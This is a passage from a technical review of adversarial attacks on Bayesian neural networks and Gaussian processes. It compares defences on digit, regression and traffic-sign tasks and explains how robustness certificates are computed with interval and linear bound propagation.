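|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 89% | 0.12 | 16.33 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 79% | 2.82 | 14.90 | 3.24 |
| Proactive, one-step attack | 96% | 67% | 93% | 0.37 | 3.56 | 0.81 |
| Proactive, mixture | 97% | 70% | 94% | 0.22 | 2.88 | 0.43 |
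| Proactive, learned attacker | 96% | 60% | 93% | 0.38 | 4.64 | 0.81 |
| Reactive, fixed posterior | 87% | 77% | 86% | 10.18 | 10.71 | 9.69 |
| Reactive, reweighted posterior | 89% | 81% | 88% | 3.46 | 4.10 | 3.38 |

The mixture consists of Gaussian noise with probability 0.4 and three one-step attacks with probability 0.2 each, all with a budget of 1. One of the three attacks targets entropy, so this model's training partly covered the entropy attack. The learned attacker is a network that takes an image and its label and outputs a distribution over changes to the image. It is trained to fool the classifier, and the two networks are trained in alternation.

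The three proactive models in the table were trained on a mix of clean and attacked images. Models trained only on attacked images were less accurate on clean digits, with 84% accuracy when the training images came from the one-step attack and 59% when they came from the learned attacker.

Under the entropy attack, the adversarially trained model was less accurate than the undefended one, and its log loss was about eight times as high. Arce and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits weaknesses in the model's uncertainty estimates. But most of the accuracy gap was already present on clean digits, since the attack lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by 8 points and the undefended model's by 7.

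The adversarial training in this experiment was also weak, because it used a single attack step, whereas Mądry and colleagues used many. A network trained this way can learn to resist that one step without resisting other nearby perturbations, which would explain why its accuracy was 44% under a one-step attack and 14% under PGD. The proactive model trained on one-step attacks did much better, and the main difference is that its inputs also receive random noise. This is good evidence for adding noise to one-step training, but it doesn't show that the framework improves on adversarial training with a strong attack.

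The defences protected the predicted label from the entropy attack but did not make the reported probabilities more useful. The mixture only matched the undefended model's log loss, and the other defences had worse log losses.

The reactive defences lost the least accuracy under PGD. The paper attributes their lower clean accuracy to oversmoothed predictions, but their log losses suggest the predictions were overconfident. Giving all ten digits the same probability would produce a log loss of 2.30. A log loss of 10.18 with 87% accuracy means the model gave almost no probability to the true digit when it was wrong. One possible cause is that nearly all the weight in the inner average falls on one or two training images. A small change to the query might not alter which images those are, so the defence would look stable. The paper doesn't say whether the attacks followed the gradient through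 the recovery step, as an adaptive attacker would.

In another test, Arce and colleagues combined digits with clothing images and kept the half with the lowest entropy. The attacks made digits look uncertain and clothing look certain. The mixture and the learned attacker gave the best accuracy at every budget, while both reactive defences were less accurate even without an attack. PGD+ in these experiments ends by raising entropy, whereas Feng and colleagues' PGD+ ends by lowering it. This may be why PGD+ left the undefended classifier with 53% accuracy, while plain PGD left it with 6%.

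### Results on regression

The same defences protected regression networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The table gives the root mean squared error on clean data and under PGD+, which for most of these models was the most damaging of four attacks. The budget was again 2:

| Defence | Wine, clean | Wine, PGD+ | Energy, clean | Energy, PGD+ | Housing, clean | Housing, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
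| None | 0.75 | 22.47 | 2.32 | 9.73 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial training | 0.76 | 8.60 | 2.41 | 8.59 | 0.31 | 3.82 |
| Proactive, mixture | 0.74 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 4.69 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Proactive, learned attacker | 0.79 | 0.96 | 2.25 | 5.91 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Reactive, reweighted posterior | 1.11 | 1.08 | 2.96 | 3.17 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The wine quality scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.9, so a model that ignored the indicators and always predicted the average would have an error of about 0.9, with or without an attack. Despite the large improvement on wine, the learned attacker's model did no better than this under attack, and the reactive defence did worse even on clean data. If the indicators had the same scale as in the earlier winery experiment, an attacker with a budget of 2 could turn almost any wine into almost any other, and no model could do much better than predicting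 the average. Smaller budgets would be a more informative test of these defences.

On the housing data, the mixture had a larger error than no defence under three of the four attacks (for example, 0.52 against 0.43 under PGD) and a smaller error only under PGD+. Adversarial training was worse than no defence under all four. The learned attacker did slightly better than no defence under each attack, but its error on clean data rose from 0.20 to 0.33, so a defender who expects few attacks might not use it.

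### What a certificate can promise

All these results depend on the attacks tried. A certificate covers every input in a region T, usually the ball around x, including inputs that no known attack would find. For a BNN, a certificate can apply to the individual posterior draws or to their averaged prediction.

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, certify the draws. They choose a set S of acceptable outputs, such as all outputs with the same top class, and define

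P_safe = probability, for γ drawn from the posterior, that f(x′,γ) is in S for every x′ in T

where f(x′,γ) is the output of the network with parameters γ. Every draw faces its own worst input, although a real attacker must choose one input for all of them. P_safe is therefore never larger than the share of draws that stay in S under the best single attack.

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) added certificates for the decision, which depends on the averaged prediction. A high P_safe doesn't always guarantee that the decision stays the same. Suppose there are two classes and 60% of the draws always favour class A, but with probabilities barely above one half. If the other 40% can become certain of class B, the averaged probability of A can fall to about 30%. A stricter S avoids this. If at least 90% of the draws always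 give A a probability above 0.9, the average is above 0.81 whatever the remaining draws do.

Earlier methods drew networks from the posterior and estimated the share that was safe. With 500 draws and a true share of 90%, such an estimate typically errs by about 1.3 percentage points, so it comes with a confidence level. The bounds by Wicker and colleagues hold with certainty, but only for the posterior the system uses, which may be a poor variational approximation of the true one.

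### Boxes in weight space

The 2020 method finds a lower bound on P_safe as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and build a box around it by allowing each weight to vary within an interval.
2. Propagate the intervals for the weights and the inputs through the network, which gives an interval for each output.
3. Keep the box if all these outputs are in S.
4. Repeat many times, and merge boxes that overlap.
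5. Add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes.

Step 2 is called interval bound propagation. The smallest and largest values of a product w·z occur at the ends of the two intervals, so the method checks four combinations for each product. It then adds the smallest values and the largest values separately and applies the activation function to both sums. When the posterior treats the weights as independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its intervals.

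Consider a single neuron with score wx + b that predicts class A when the score is at least 0. Let the posterior for w have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the posterior for b have mean −1 and standard deviation 0.25. The input is x = 1 and the budget is 0.2, so x′ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Three boxes that don't overlap pass the check:

| Weight w | Bias b | Lowest possible score | Posterior probability |
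|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.5 | −1.2 to −0.8 | 0.8 × 1.5 − 1.2 = 0 | 39.3% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | −0.8 to 0 | 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.4 | 14.5% |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | −2 to 0 | 0.8 × 2.5 − 2 = 0 | 15.7% |

P_safe is therefore at least 69.5%. In this simple case we can also compute its exact value, 89.8%. Using more and smaller boxes would bring the bound closer to that value.

To certify the decision, the defender bounds the probability of A within each box and takes a weighted average. If the neuron turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 0.4 gives 60%. The three boxes then contribute 36%, and the uncovered part of the posterior counts as 0. Since 36% is below one half, this doesn't certify the decision. But the lowest averaged probability of A in the ball is about 64%, so certification can fail even when no attack exists in the ball.

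The decision can be harder to change than the labels from individual draws. With a budget of 0.4, about 30% of the draws would change their label for some input in the ball. But the mean score is 2x′ − 1, so the decision stays the same for any budget below 0.5.

### How far the published bounds reach

Interval propagation gives looser bounds with every layer because it doesn't account for how neurons' values depend on each other. For example, if two neurons both output x′ and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But if x′ is between 0.8 and 1.2, interval propagation gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. Linear bound propagation reduces this looseness by replacing the constant ends of each interval with linear functions of the input and the weights.

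In 2020, Wicker and colleagues compared intervals with linear functions on an aircraft collision-avoidance task, using a network with four inputs, nine possible advisories and a hidden layer of 512 neurons. They certified four properties, including that the network always advises a descent in certain regions of the input space. The lower bounds on P_safe were between 97.0% and 99.99% with intervals and between 98.0% and 99.99% with linear functions. Linear functions took about five times as long, and the longest run took 12 minutes.

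On MNIST, perturbations were limited to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.025 for networks with one hidden layer and 0.001 for networks with two. For a network with two layers of 256 neurons, P_safe was above 90% for more than half of 100 test images. For a network with two layers of 512 neurons and almost 700,000 weights, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 posterior draws.

These radii are much smaller than the budget of 0.3 in the attacks by Feng and colleagues. The radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the ball contains no other 8-bit image.

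The number of weights alone makes certification difficult. For one box to hold 90% of the posterior over a million independent weights, each interval must extend more than five standard deviations on either side of its mean, and every network in the box must be safe. This is possible only if the posterior is narrow. Such bounds therefore work best for posteriors whose draws are nearly identical, whereas diverse draws seemed to help Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) against attacks on uncertainty. The method accepts HMC samples, but the published MNIST bounds are for variational posteriors.

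### Certifying the uncertainty

The 2023 paper also computes upper bounds, which can certify that a model remains uncertain. Wicker and colleagues trained a convolutional BNN with 471,000 parameters to distinguish speed limits from warning signs in colour images with 2,352 input values. They combined certification with adversarial training to obtain useful bounds at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

For one photograph of a 50 km/h sign, the probability of "speed limit" was at least 81% throughout the ball, so no attack within the budget can change that label. For a nonsense sign, neither class's probability could exceed 75% anywhere in the ball, so no attack within the budget can make the model confident about it.

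These figures also bound the predictive entropy. With two classes, entropy is at most 0.70 bits if one class has a probability of at least 81%, and at least 0.81 bits if neither class can exceed 75%. A threshold of 0.75 bits would therefore accept the speed limit sign and reject the nonsense sign under any attack within the budget. Detection by uncertainty otherwise lacks such a guarantee, though this one covers only two images and a change of two brightness levels.

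The certificate doesn't identify the kind of uncertainty. A prediction can stay below 75% because the draws disagree or because each draw splits its probability for the sign between classes. A system that monitors mutual information would also need bounds on the entropies of the individual draws.

### Gaussian processes

A model with a simple posterior is easier to certify. In the linear regression with known noise, an ℓ2 attacker can shift the predictive mean by at most ε‖μ_n‖₂, and this bound is a certificate for the mean. The epistemic variance is also bounded. With a thousand training points and x = (1, 1), an input change of length 0.1 can raise it from 0.0020 to at most about 0.0023.

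A similar bound holds for regression with a Gaussian process, because its predictive mean is a weighted sum of similarities between the test input and the training inputs. Suppose the similarity at distance d is exp(−d²/2), and two training inputs at distances 0.5 and 2 from the test input have weights 1.5 and −0.8. The mean is 1.22. Moving the test input by 0.1 changes each distance by at most 0.1, so the first similarity stays between 0.835 and 0.923 and the second between 0.110 and 0.165. The mean therefore stays between 1.12 and 1.30. This argument works in any number of dimensions and needs no boxes in weight space.

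Cardelli and others published guarantees for Gaussian process regression in 2018, and Blaas and others did so for classification in 2020. Wicker and colleagues explain that these methods don't carry over to BNNs because a nonlinear network with normally distributed weights doesn't produce normally distributed outputs. One could approximate the BNN with a Gaussian process and certify the approximation, but the guarantee would then apply only to the approximation.

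### Simpler measures

In their evasion study, Arce and colleagues suggest three less demanding precautions: protecting influential features, reducing collinearity and keeping the model secret. They call these "only partial solutions" and want designers to plan for attacks from the start.

Protecting a feature also makes certification easier. If the attacker can't alter an indicator, its interval in T shrinks to a single point, and every bound that depends on it becomes tighter. A defender could compute certificates with different features fixed, then secure the features that improve the bounds most.

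Reducing collinearity makes it harder to inflate the predictive variance, but it can make the mean easier to move. Suppose two covariates are copies of the same measurement and the outcome is twice that measurement. If both coefficients have the same prior, each is estimated at about 1, and an ℓ2 attacker who can alter the copies separately can shift the mean by up to 1.41ε. If the defender drops one copy, the remaining coefficient is about 2 and the largest shift is 2ε. Limiting changes by Mahalanobis distance avoids this side effect because the defender can keep both copies.

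Secrecy protected the variance better than the mean in the gray-box tests, but this protection weakens if the attacker can learn about the model by querying it. A certificate remains valid even if the attacker knows the model, the posterior and the training data.
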